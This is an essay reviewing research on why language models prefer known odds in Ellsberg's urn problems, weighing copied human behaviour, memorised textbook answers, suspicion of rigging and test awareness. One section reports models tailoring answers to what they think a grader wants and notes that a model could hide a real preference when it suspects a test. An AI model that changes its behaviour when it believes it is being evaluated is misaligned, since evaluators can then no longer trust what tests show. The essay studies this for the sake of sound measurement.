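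The cost of copying people may also matter. In the currency studies, models copied less when copying was expensive. In a follow-up, GPT-4o answered all the coin tosses at once, and the description of human behaviour then affected its choices only when the possible loss equalled the possible gain. In Ellsberg's problem, copying people costs a model with an even prior nothing, so even a weak habit of copying might determine its choice. The same habit might not produce a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. Bose found essentially no such effect in gpt-oss-120B even after naming the experiment, but the prompts in that test stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective.

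### A warning that made things worse

If models copy the behaviour they read about, describing a bias to prevent it could backfire. Bini and colleagues seem to have found an example. They had GPT-4o summarise the 1979 paper in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory, an account of how people's choices depart from expected utility. They gave the summary to twelve models and told them to think as rational investors and avoid the mistakes it described.

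The models answered three questions about prospect theory. Adding the summary and warning to the rational-investor instruction lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20 points.

Bini and colleagues attribute the result to information overload. They also tried a long four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, but rational answers fell by only about 10 points, which was not statistically significant. This makes length a less convincing explanation, though still a possible one. The summary described human behaviour in detail, and two of the three questions came from the same 1979 paper, so the summary could have made the human answers easier to retrieve. A summary of equal length on an unrelated subject would have been a useful control.

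The rise in human-like answers was significant only at the 10% level, and that calculation is shaky with just three questions. None of the questions involved unknown odds. The result is a reason to be careful about explaining ambiguity aversion to a model before testing for it, but it doesn't show that training text causes it.

### Why famous problems make a poor sample

There is also a statistical reason to distrust results from published experiments. Researchers usually want to know how a model would behave across many choices with unknown odds, not just in Ellsberg's example. Ludwig and colleagues show that generalising this way requires a condition they call "no training leakage".

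The argument compares two probabilities for each problem. Let *a* be the chance that the problem is in the model's training data, and *b* the chance given that a researcher chose it for the study. For a problem that is in the training data, the leakage term is *b*/*a* − 1. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9, the term is 8. If the researcher's choice is unrelated to whether the problem is in the training data, *b* equals *a* and the term is zero. The bias in the study's average depends on these terms multiplied by the model's results on each problem, so leakage distorts the average when it is correlated with the model's answers.

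Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted variable bias, in which a hidden factor influences both sides of a comparison. Here, that factor is the model's exposure to the problem in training. Ellsberg's problem is famous, which is why researchers choose it and why it is in the training data.

Suppose a model takes the known option in every famous problem but in only 60% of unfamiliar ones. A study that used only famous problems would report a rate of 100%, however many runs it included. Ludwig and colleagues apply the same reasoning to simulations of human participants. They argue that published experiments are probably in the training data, so the important question is how models behave in entirely new designs.

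Telling the model to ignore what it has read is unlikely to help. When Ludwig and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to disregard anything later than a bill's introduction, it still completed 330 bill descriptions exactly, compared with 344 without the instruction. With a similar instruction, exact completions of financial headlines rose from 60 to 73. Ludwig and colleagues recommend testing open models on text written after those models were released. For ambiguity aversion, a new urn problem would rule out word-for-word recall, but the model might still associate the problem with the textbook answer.

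The leakage argument limits what a test on Ellsberg's problem can establish, but it doesn't identify the cause of the answer.

### When a learned answer is a disposition

One objection to the textbook explanation is that people learn their attitudes from their culture too. Someone whose parents warned them never to bet without knowing the odds may avoid unknown odds for life, and we wouldn't call their caution fake because we knew where it came from. Everything a language model does depends on its training, so learning a preference from text can't by itself make the preference fake.

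The important question is what the choice depends on now. Suppose two students have both read about Ellsberg. One memorised "known urn" for an exam. The other became wary of unstated odds and now asks how often a warranty pays out before buying it. Both would give the same answer about the urns, but only the second is disposed to avoid unknown odds, including in situations the book doesn't cover.

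If a model matched human choices on average, we still couldn't tell which student it resembles. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models' overall choices looked human in tasks where they learned about the options from experience. But the models relied heavily on the most recent outcomes, in a way that people did not.

By this standard, word-for-word recall is not a disposition to avoid unknown odds, because it depends on the wording of a particular problem. The looser link is harder to classify. It is still a textbook answer if it covers only urns and coloured balls, but if it extends to investments, medical treatments and anything else with missing probabilities, it is the disposition described in the previous section, one the model learned from textbooks. There is probably no sharp line between a textbook answer and a disposition.

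A habit of copying people is a real disposition, but it differs from an aversion to unknown odds. In the coin-toss study by Yechiam and Tarabeih, reversing the report of how people behave was enough to turn Qwen from loss averse to slightly gain seeking. If the same habit explains choices between urns, telling a model that most people prefer the unknown urn should make it switch. A model that avoids unknown odds for its own reasons might give the report some weight but should usually still choose the known urn.

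## The case that models suspect a trap or a test

Both explanations so far assume that the model takes the bet at face value. But a model might choose the known urn because of what it believes about the person who wrote the prompt.

Suspicion and test awareness are easy to confuse. Suspicion is the belief that whoever filled the unknown urn wanted the model to lose, so it concerns the odds. Test awareness is the belief that somebody will grade the model's answer, which implies nothing about what the urn contains. A model can hold either belief without the other, just as a student taking an exam expects a grade but still trusts that the coin in question 3 is fair.

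The two beliefs also call for different remedies. Telling a model that nobody rigged the urn might remove its suspicion, but the model would have just as much reason to wonder what the grader wants.

### A rigged urn in numbers

Suppose a prompt offers a model $100 for drawing red from the unknown urn. The model thinks there is a probability *s* that someone left out all the red balls, and that otherwise red has an even chance. It can't win from a rigged urn, so its overall chance of winning is

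*s* × 0 + (1 − *s*) × 0.5 = (1 − *s*)/2.

If *s* is 0.2, the chance of winning is 0.4, so the bet is worth $40, compared with $50 for the known urn. Even a 2% suspicion lowers the chance to 0.49, which is enough to make the known urn the better bet.

This is a pessimistic single prior, and the model is maximising expected value in the ordinary way. As long as only red pays, measuring how much the model would give up to avoid the unknown urn doesn't distinguish this from the maxmin rule. With *s* at 0.4, the chance of winning from the unknown urn is 0.3 under this prior, so the model would abandon the known urn only when that urn held fewer than 30 red balls. A model that applied the maxmin rule to priors from 0.3 to 0.7 would switch at the same point.

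In the urn experiment by Tak and colleagues, only red paid, and their sample prompt doesn't indicate who filled the urn. Even a slight suspicion of a trap could therefore explain why most of the models nearly always chose the known urn.

A person can be pessimistic about an urn without suspecting a trick. *A Contextual Risk Model for the Ellsberg Paradox* (2011) lists several thoughts that could influence people facing the three-colour problem, including that there might just happen to be few black balls and that "there may even have been some kind of trickery involved" in filling the urn. Both thoughts make black look less likely, but only the second involves someone with a motive, so only that one should change when the chooser learns who filled the urn.

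### Rigging one urn against two colours

A model that suspects the unknown urn is rigged against red should choose that urn when black pays, because an urn with no red balls contains only black ones. Even a model that is certain of rigging, but has no idea which colour is missing, should give each colour an even chance. A preference for the known urn on both colours therefore seems to rule out suspicion as the explanation.

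Known-urn shares for red and black that add up to more than 100% rule out a single prior only if both bets are about one urn that somebody filled beforehand. When red and black appear in separate prompts, the colour on offer is a clue. A model might wonder why anyone is offering it red, put the probability of red at 0.4, and do the same for black in the next run. The two shares could then add up to far more than 100%, even though the model had a single prior in every run.

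Bini and colleagues told models to treat each scenario as completely separate, which similarly allows a model to imagine two urns, one rigged against red and the other against black.

The experimenter could also cheat after the bet. The statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out in 1992 that Ellsberg's pattern makes sense if people suspect the experimenter of using a different procedure from the one described. A sealed urn in a laboratory offers some protection against later tampering, but a prompt only describes an urn, so nothing prevents a model from assuming that the colours will depend on its answer.

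### Who fills the urn

Ellsberg anticipated the problem in his doctoral thesis, where he asked readers to imagine that the person offering the bets knew no more about the unknown urn than they did. Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, knew of no experiment that fully met his conditions.

Most experiments don't explain how the unknown urn got its contents. *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?* (Li, Fairley and Fenneman, 2024) surveyed 69 studies from roughly a decade. In 55 of them, the experimenter supplied at least one unknown urn without further explanation. The others used lotteries, natural quantities such as temperatures, mechanical devices or other people. One team had an author's four-year-old son fill the urn, assuming that small children are less strategic than adults.

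Dominiak and Duersch tested whether the motive of the person filling the urn matters. Their version of the three-colour problem used 10 balls of a known colour and 20 of two other colours in unknown proportions. Each of the 104 choosers made both of the usual choices for €4 a bet. In one condition, another participant filled the urn and earned whatever the chooser won. In a second, the filler started with €12 and lost whatever the chooser won. In the third, the experimenter filled the urn, as usual.

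| Who filled the urn | Choosers who took the known odds both times |
|---|---|
| A participant who gained when the chooser won | 22.6% |
| A participant who lost when the chooser won | 48.5% |
| The experimenter | 57.5% |

The result with the friendly filler differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Dominiak and Duersch conclude that people treat the ordinary experiment as a game against the experimenter.

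The average number of wins illustrates their reasoning. Someone who takes the known odds both times wins one bet on average, whatever the urn contains. Someone who bets on black and then on "black or yellow" averages 4/3 wins if all 20 unknown balls are black, but only 2/3 if they are all yellow. A hostile person filling the urn who expected these bets would use yellow balls. Taking the known odds protects against this and doesn't require a dislike of ambiguity.

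But taking the unknown odds both times, black and then "red or yellow", also wins one bet on average whatever the urn contains. Only 8.7% of choosers did this, while 44.2% took the known odds both times. Fear of whoever filled the urn can't easily explain why they so strongly preferred one safe pattern to the other.

The friendly condition removed suspicion, but it also gave both players a reason to settle on the same colour, and many tried to. Some of the fall to 22.6% therefore probably comes from players trying to coordinate.

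Chen's experiment, in which participants preferred the unknown odds, has a similar complication. In 16 sessions in Zurich, 418 people each picked one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to send to the others. This choice did not affect their own winnings. They could then bet on a coin toss or on which symbol most of the other participants had picked. Nobody, including the experimenter, knew the answer in advance.

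The symbol bets were more popular in 14 of the 16 sessions, and people still preferred them in a follow-up that paid out on the bet they chose. However, participants tended to bet on the symbol they had sent. They may have assumed that other people thought as they did, which would make the symbol bet seem to have a better than even chance of winning. Chen accepts that this could have outweighed a small aversion to ambiguity.

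Other experiments, however, suggest that people avoid ambiguous urns even when the experimenter doesn't choose the contents. Oechssler and Roomets filled their urn with a crude mechanical device, and most people still avoided it. In an experiment with 233 students, Li and colleagues compared four ways of filling the urn: by the experimenter, by another participant, by lottery, and from temperatures in foreign cities. They found no significant difference in ambiguity aversion.

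Who fills the urn seems to matter to people in some designs, especially when whoever fills it has an obvious stake in the result. But the students in the experiment by Li and colleagues all chose their own winning colour, which may have removed most of the reason for suspicion in every condition.

### Letting the chooser pick the colour

Suppose someone fills and seals the urn before the chooser secretly picks a colour. The filler can't reliably rig the urn against the chooser's colour, because it hasn't been picked yet and they can only guess. If they leave out red and the chooser picks black, the chooser is certain to win.

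A chooser who suspects that red is missing should therefore bet on black, and one who can't tell which colour is missing has an even chance of winning with either. Neither chooser's suspicion is a reason to prefer the known urn.

Li and colleagues point out that this remedy has a limit, because participants may think the experimenter knows which colour is popular and has left some of it out. People can respond by choosing the unpopular colour or tossing a coin, but a language model may find this harder. If it names red in nearly every run, someone filling the urn who had seen its earlier answers could predict the next one. Stating in the prompt that the urn was sealed before anyone knew who would be betting can help, although a very suspicious model might not believe it.

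Even with this protection, the students showed some ambiguity aversion. On average, they valued a bet on a two-colour urn filled by the experimenter as if it had a 46% chance of winning. Suspicion probably doesn't explain much of the four-point gap from 50%.

Another approach is to make the bet pay if two draws from the same urn match in colour, with the first ball put back before the second draw. If the proportion of red balls is *p*, the chance of winning is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 0.5 for an urn with equal numbers of each colour and higher for any other, so rigging the contents can only help the chooser. If a model still preferred the known urn, suspicion that the other urn was rigged would not explain its choice.

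### What a graded model might answer

Test awareness affects the choice differently, because it depends on what the model thinks the grader wants.

If the model thinks the grader is looking for human-like behaviour, it should give the typical human answer and choose the known urn. Bose found something like this with psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Asch's participants judged the lengths of lines after hearing several people secretly working with him give the same wrong answer. About a third of real participants go along with the group.

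In Bose's version of the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B read the wrong answers of five scripted group members. It never followed them when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but followed them 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes after stating the correct length. Two Llama models followed them less than 1% of the time with either prompt.

When the experiment was named, the rate was more than twice the human one, so gpt-oss-120B exaggerated the human result. A model trying to look human could exaggerate ambiguity aversion in the same way and choose the known urn in every run. But naming an experiment is different from grading an answer, and Bose notes that the name itself may act as an instruction to conform.

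A model that expects to be graded on rationality would look for the expected-utility answer. When the known urn is slightly worse, that answer requires choosing the unknown urn for at least one colour, so a model that would otherwise avoid unknown odds might hide its aversion.

The model might also think that the grader values prudence. In the human version Chen describes, participants offered two otherwise equally good bets may feel that the experimenter expects them to take the less uncertain one. Unlike a general habit of caution learned in training, this motive should weaken when the model doesn't think anyone is grading it.

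In Ellsberg's standard problem, the human answer and the cautious answer are the same, but they differ when winning is unlikely. Li and colleagues also used urns with ten possible colours, only one of which won. On average, people valued the bet on the unknown urn as if it had a 23% to 26% chance of winning, instead of 10%. The answer sheet may explain part of this. Its options ran from 2% to 40%, so careless answers near the middle would also look like a preference for the unknown urn. If the pattern is real, the typical human answer here is the unknown urn.

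| What the model thinks the grader wants | Both urns hold 100 balls, 50 winning balls in the known urn | The same, but 49 winning balls in the known urn | Ten colours, one of which wins, with 10 winning balls in the known urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The typical human answer | Known | Usually known | Unknown |
| The expected-utility answer, with an even prior | Either | Unknown | Either |
| The most cautious answer | Known | Known | Known |

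Test awareness could therefore create an apparent aversion to unknown odds or conceal a real one. It could also push two models in opposite directions, leaving their average unchanged even though both responded to the test. A model that has learned only the slogan "people prefer known risks" might get the human answer wrong in the last column.

### What models have written about traps and tests

Models have voiced both beliefs in published transcripts, but none of the known examples concerns an Ellsberg problem.

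The closest evidence comes from Tak and colleagues, who printed some of Qwen3-8B's reasoning about simple money choices. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, the model wrote that "the user might be testing if I can follow the instructions". It also raised the possibility that the test was whether it knew that an AI can't receive money. Its reasoning settled on "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30. The suspected test took up much of the reasoning but apparently had no effect on the choice.

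In another run of the same question, Tak and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make it sound angry. This time its response raised the possibility that "it's a trick question where B", the $30, "is a trap". The doubt was about the offer rather than a grader. The model found no catch and took the money.

When the choice was $105 tomorrow or $100 today, the unaltered model wrote that the question might be a test of the idea that money is better sooner, and answered that it was indifferent. Tak and colleagues chose these transcripts to illustrate the effects of emotion, so the transcripts don't show how often such remarks occur.

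Suspicion of an opponent is easier to find. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate, and each does better that round by refusing. Some opponents copied the model's previous move, so its best reply against them was to cooperate.

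In one of those games, the model first considered that the opponent might be copying it, then wrote that the opponent might be "trying to exploit my behavior" and refused to cooperate. A method for reading the model's internal activations picked up words such as "exploit" about 600 tokens (small pieces of text) before the model wrote the word. Across games against copying opponents, reasoning lowered the average probability the model gave to the best move from 0.71 to 0.35.

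This shows that a model can reason itself into distrust and act on it. It is only indirect evidence about urns, because the game has a real opponent with known payoffs. The internal readings are also hard to interpret. Words about exploitation were most common against opponents who moved at random or always cooperated. Those opponents are the easiest to exploit, so the words may sometimes have reflected the model's own chance to exploit them.

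The lack of an Ellsberg transcript is weak evidence against either belief. Bini and colleagues asked for a short explanation with every choice, and those explanations would be a good place to look. But a model may not write down everything that influences it, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats openly stated test awareness as a lower bound on the true amount.

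### A trap in the wording or a famous problem

A model can suspect a trap from what a prompt leaves out, even if it doesn't recognise Ellsberg's problem. The sample prompt from Tak and colleagues gives exact numbers for one urn and describes the other's red/black ratio as "unspecified". A car buyer who knew no decision theory would probably still wonder why a dealer gave the exact mileage of one car and called the other's "unspecified".

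Recognising the problem could instead make a model less suspicious of the odds. Nobody cheats in Ellsberg's story, so a model that knows the story may assume that the unknown urn is not rigged. The same recognition could also make the model more aware that it is probably in an experiment.

Models can also show test awareness when the problem isn't famous. The choice between $20 and $30 isn't a well-known puzzle, yet Qwen3-8B's output included speculation about what the user was testing. An artificial choice and a strict answer format may be enough to prompt such speculation.

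These differences suggest two changes to the prompt. The first is to give an innocent reason for the missing information, such as a lost record of how many balls of each colour went into the urn. This should reduce suspicion while leaving the problem just as recognisable. The second is to replace the urns and coloured balls with a new story, which should make Ellsberg's problem harder to recognise. But if the new story still gives the odds for only one option, a model that suspects a trap has the same reason to avoid the option without odds.

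## Whether the choice survives a new story

If a model chooses the known urn because it recognises Ellsberg's problem, it should do so less often when the problem is reworded without urns, balls or colours. If it instead avoids unknown odds, or distrusts whoever left them out, it should still prefer the option with stated odds, as long as the new story omits the odds for the other option. Rewording can therefore provide evidence for or against textbook recognition, but it can't separate the other two explanations.

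### The two urns as two depots

The two-urn problem could be reworded like this:

> A repair company has two depots, North and South. Each holds 100 valves in identical boxes. Every valve is either type K or type M, and both types cost the same. North has 50 of each. A computer failure erased South's stock record, so nobody knows how many of each type it has. A customer has ordered one valve. You choose the depot, and a worker there sends one box at random, with no time to open it. The company earns $100 if the valve is the type the customer needs and nothing otherwise. Question 1: Suppose the customer needs type K. Do you choose North, choose South, or have no preference? Question 2: Suppose instead that the customer needs type M. The depots hold the same valves as in Question 1. Do you choose North, choose South, or have no preference?

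| Two-urn problem | Depot problem |
|---|---|
| Known urn with 50 red and 50 black balls | North, with 50 valves of each type |
| Unknown urn with 100 balls | South, with 100 valves and no stock record |
| Drawing a ball unseen | Sending an unopened box at random |
| Bet on red | Order for type K |
| Bet on black | Order for type M |
| $100 or nothing | $100 or nothing |

The story needs to give the model no reason to think that either type is more common in South, and this symmetry has to come from equal ignorance about the two types. Tossing a coin to decide which design gets the name K would also guarantee symmetry, but it would remove the ambiguity, just as tossing a coin to pick the colour does with the urns.

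The story has only one customer for a similar reason. Suppose one customer ordered a type K valve, another ordered the other type, and South could restock between orders to keep the same mix. If a share *q* of its valves were type K, using South for both orders would fill *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 order on average, so the unknown mix would not affect expected earnings.

The erased record gives an innocent explanation for the missing number, so it may also reduce suspicion. The urn problem used for comparison should therefore have an erased record too. Otherwise, if the model chose the stated odds less often in the depot problem, we wouldn't know whether the new story or the innocent explanation was responsible.

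Missing records are also more like everyday uncertainty than urns are. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* quotes Einhorn and Hogarth's complaint that urns and coin tosses hide how rarely we know exactly what produces real-world outcomes.

### GPT-4 as a fruit importer

Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) report the closest existing test in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases, using a standard wording and two business versions of each test. For ambiguity aversion, they used Ellsberg's three-colour problem.

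In one business version, the model was importing exotic fruit, and exactly one of three fruits would become popular. Mangosteen had a one-in-three chance. Durian and rambutan had a combined two-in-three chance, with an unknown split. The model chose between mangosteen and durian, then between mangosteen plus rambutan and durian plus rambutan. The other version used the same probabilities for three possible product regulations, with a one-in-three chance for energy efficiency.

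Chen and colleagues made 30 calls to each model in each condition, using June 2023 versions. GPT-4 was ambiguity averse with the urn and the regulations but ambiguity seeking with the fruit, where it tended towards the option with unknown odds in both choices. The reversal was nearly as strong as the original effect. The chi-squared statistics, which measure how much the answers changed between the two choices, were 39.5 for the urn, 37.3 for the regulations and 32.3 for the fruit.

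A fixed belief about durian can't explain this reversal. If GPT-4 thought durian had a better than one-in-three chance, or was more profitable, it should have preferred durian both alone and with rambutan, because rambutan appears in both of the paired options. A habit of choosing the first or second option can't explain it either, since the option with known odds came first in one choice and second in the other. GPT-4 may have valued the combinations for some other reason, such as diversification, or misused the combined probability.

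The regulation result is some evidence that GPT-4's choices don't depend on a memory specific to urns. But both business versions kept Ellsberg's unusual probabilities and included a statement that the exact split was uncertain, so GPT-4 could still have recognised the problem's structure. Neither textbook recognition nor a general disposition to avoid unknown odds easily explains the fruit result, because both predict the same pattern in all three stories.

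*AI Thinks Like Us*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, describes the biases as "rather stable across different business situations". GPT-4's ambiguity aversion was an exception, since it reversed between situations. We don't know whether current models would show the same reversal.

### How much a story changes other risky choices

A single new story can mislead even when the numbers stay the same. *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) used original stories, each with choices of equal expected value, to test whether models take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning.

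In a story about a championship match, the models chose the riskiest strategy 85.6% of the time when their team was losing and 0.8% of the time when the score was level. A story about a business merger produced almost no difference. The effect reversed in a story about changing careers, where the models chose the safe option 87.2% of the time when facing losses and 41.6% when facing gains. When Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics, the effect disappeared.

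Payne concludes that the language of a story affects how much risk a model takes. But the championship result may partly reflect good sense. The losing team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, and the safe strategy would only stop it from falling another half a point behind. A coach in that position should probably gamble, whatever the expected number of points.

This could also explain an apparent conflict with *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), in which reasoning models barely responded to whether a gamble was described as a gain or a loss. Payne's reasoning models responded strongly to the championship story, but that story also gave them a practical reason to take risks.

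Ge and colleagues tested 20 models on gambles that resembled famous ones without copying them. They presented the gambles either as stated odds or as a list of past payoffs. Reasoning models chose similarly in both forms, while conversational models changed their choices much more. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning caused this difference. A reasoning model may therefore be less affected by the depot story than GPT-4 was by the fruit, though none of these gambles tested ambiguity aversion.

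A story can still change recent models' choices when no risk is involved. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between standard and premium products. The products and prices stayed the same, but the models were on average more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than a routine replacement.

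Rewording the same story can also change a model's choices. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) measured how much more often models chose a safe option when the prompt described gains instead of losses. This gap varied by 7 to 50 percentage points across the original wording and two paraphrases, depending on the model. The depot problem would therefore need several paraphrases as well as several alternative stories.

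Two of their four scenarios gave the chance of success only as a range, from 10% to 50%. But the alternative was a sure outcome, so preferring it could come from ordinary risk aversion.

Chandramouli and Gernand also found that when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read extra information before choosing, they took the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every scenario but one. The exception was a disease outbreak in which the safe option meant that 400 people would certainly die, and the models chose it 73% and 66% of the time, respectively. This scenario closely resembles a famous problem in which people tend to gamble to avoid certain deaths. The models may have recognized the problem or reacted to the mention of deaths, but the study did not test which.

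### Rewording exam questions and probabilities

Exam questions give a rough idea of how much models depend on familiar wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions and 56.4% on paraphrases. It fell to 54.5% when the questions described key people, things or events indirectly instead of naming them.

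Results varied widely around the average. Indirect wording lowered accuracy by 19.8 points in law and in ethics but by only 2.1 points in history. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and its accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the paraphrases, perhaps because its own phrasing was easier for it to process. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, which is suspiciously close to guessing. The averages by subject are also inconsistent with the overall average, since they imply an original accuracy of 66.0% and a fall of 11.5 points with indirect wording, instead of 7.0.

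Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, also found that two small models were less accurate on paraphrased science questions. Such drops may come partly from harder wording rather than a failure to recall memorized questions, especially when the model has to work out what a question refers to.

A fall of 5 to 7 points would make little difference to Ellsberg's problem, because a model that had always chosen the known urn would still choose the stated odds in more than 90% of runs. Even if rewording didn't change the choice at all, the choice could still come from memory. In older work, Arena showed that a model with 13 billion parameters could score 85.9 on MMLU after training on reworded versions of the test's questions.

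Another way to change the wording is to replace numbers with phrases such as "likely" or "doubtful". In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first estimated the probability that matched each of 14 such phrases in each model's choices. They offered the model a choice between a stated chance of winning a prize and a chance described by the phrase, and found the stated chance at which it chose each option half the time. They then replaced the numbers in a set of lotteries with phrases that matched approximately the same probabilities.

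Most models' general attitude to risk stayed fairly stable. How models weighed losses and treated probabilities changed more, particularly in smaller ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that phrases and numbers are not interchangeable, even when they seem to express the same chance.

Their matching method can't separate how a model interprets a word from its ambiguity aversion. A model might treat "likely" as about 80% but accept a stated chance of 70% to avoid the vague one. The researchers would then record a match of 70%, just as they would for a model that treated "likely" as 70% and had no aversion to ambiguity.

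### Helzner's thirty urns

Helzner's urn experiments changed the amount of missing information instead of the story. The 30 gambles had prizes from $0 to $3 and came in three grades of ambiguity:

| Grade | Gambles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100 balls: 40 red, 30 blue, 20 green and 10 white |
| Moderate | 12 | 90 balls: 30 red, at least 15 black and at least 15 yellow |
| High | 10 | 90 balls: 30 red, and 60 black or yellow in an unknown mixture |

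The chance of drawing black is between 1/6 and 1/2 in the moderate example and between zero and 2/3 in the high example. A model that used a single prior and treated black and yellow alike would give black a 1/3 chance in both. A model that applied the maxmin rule to every possible mixture would use the lowest chance, which is 1/6 in the moderate example and zero in the high one, so a bet on black should become less attractive when more information is missing.

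Helzner did not compare the grades in this way. The analysis combined all 30 gambles to estimate one number, the sensitivity of the model's choices to expected utility. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) reports that for GPT-4o this number fell from about 110 at temperature zero to 52 at temperature 1.5. GPT-4o's choices therefore followed expected utility less closely as its output became more random, but this doesn't show how it treated the missing information.

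In *From Insurance to Urns*, Helzner explains that if a model valued ambiguous gambles differently, the combined estimate would mix that effect with everything else that influenced its choices. The method, which assumes a single prior, also can't reliably recover the model's beliefs. In the later methodological study, Helzner found that realistic amounts of data only weakly determined beliefs and utilities, because different combinations of the two can produce nearly the same choices.

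It would help to analyse the three grades separately, which Helzner lists as a priority for future work. The gambles would also need to differ only in how much information is missing. The depot problem could use the same idea by letting part of South's record survive, showing for example that it has at least 25 valves of each type.

### What can go wrong with a disguise

The new story may lead a model to assume that one type is more common, for example that K is rarer because it is an older design. Researchers can check by asking, in separate runs, for the probability that a valve from South is type K and that it is type M. If the answers are 40% and 60%, choosing North for K and South for M is ordinary expected-value reasoning.

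The probabilities a model states don't always predict its behaviour, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines whether models' reported beliefs match their actions. A sensible addition would be a choice that doesn't rely on a reported number. If the order must come from South, would the model prefer the customer to need K or M? Both options have unknown odds, so ambiguity aversion gives no reason to prefer either. A consistent preference would suggest that the model treats one type as more common. Swapping the letters between runs would show whether they caused the preference.

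The story can also make one option attractive for reasons unrelated to the odds. A model might avoid South because a depot that loses its records sounds badly run. To test this, the researchers could add that South's staff have since counted the valves and found 50 of each type. The odds are then known for both depots, so if the model still prefers North, it must be for another reason.

A new story may simply be harder to follow. Chen and colleagues report that even in the standard urn problem, GPT-3.5 often failed to understand that the combined number of black and yellow balls was fixed, and so gave illogical answers. After the model chooses a depot, researchers could ask it how many valves South holds and what the company earns if the wrong type arrives. They could also include a version with full records for both depots, one of them better stocked with the type the customer needs. If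 the model chooses the wrong depot in that version, researchers can't learn much from its other choices about how it responds to ambiguity.

The model may recognize Ellsberg's problem despite the new story, and this is the hardest problem to fix. Two options with equal numbers of outcomes, one with a known mix and one with an unknown mix, may be enough to identify it, whatever the objects are called. Researchers can ask the model afterwards whether the problem is familiar and, if so, what it resembles. They should not ask beforehand, because the question could prompt the model to associate the choice with a famous experiment.

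A leading question may also produce false recognition. Asking the same question about ordinary stocking decisions with no famous counterpart would show how often the model wrongly answers "yes". A "no" isn't conclusive either, since a model can reproduce a published result without being able to name its source.

A better test would compare several stories that models recognise at different rates. If models choose the option with stated odds less often in the stories they rarely recognise, that would support the textbook explanation, provided they understand all the stories equally well. If how often they choose it hardly changes, memory of Ellsberg's problem becomes a less likely explanation, although a model may still have learned a broader rule about missing odds from the same textbooks.

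## What models choose when the famous answer is wrong

If a model gives the famous answer to a problem that has been altered to make that answer wrong, it is probably responding to how the problem looks rather than to its odds. Researchers have tested models on altered riddles, puzzles and a coin game, but apparently not on altered urn problems.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the changed version he rides out on Monday, so Sunday can simply mean the day.

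Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 questions ten times. Another model marked the answers, accepting alternative solutions that were logical. A human marker checked 240 of the answers and agreed closely with the model's marks.

The models got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the copies, and all nine did worse on the copies. A hundred people, who answered six questions each, got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the copies right, so the copies aren't hard in themselves. Of the models' wrong answers to the copies, 90.8% came from treating them as if they still contained the trick.

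A model trained on the internet has good reason to expect a trick in a question that ends "How is this possible?", because such questions usually have one. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this may be a sensible inference from the training data, but point out that the models still failed to check whether the question they were given had a trick.

A few of the official answers are also debatable. One copy is about when Christmas ends, and the answer key gives 25 December, though many Christians would say early January. But each copy accounts for only about 3.3 percentage points, so bad answer keys would have to affect around ten of the 30 copies to explain the whole gap.

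### Completing a riddle from its first words

Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the originals. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. In a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while after 60% the rest was mostly a stock ending that a model could guess. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by how much of the real text it reproduced in the right order, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly word for word.

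| Model | Riddles completed nearly word for word | Originals right | Copies right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
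| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that completed more riddles tended to get more of the originals right. Across individual riddles, when a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the real text, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the copy were 0.76 times as high. A model that would otherwise have an even chance on both would solve the original about 59% of the time and the copy about 43% of the time.

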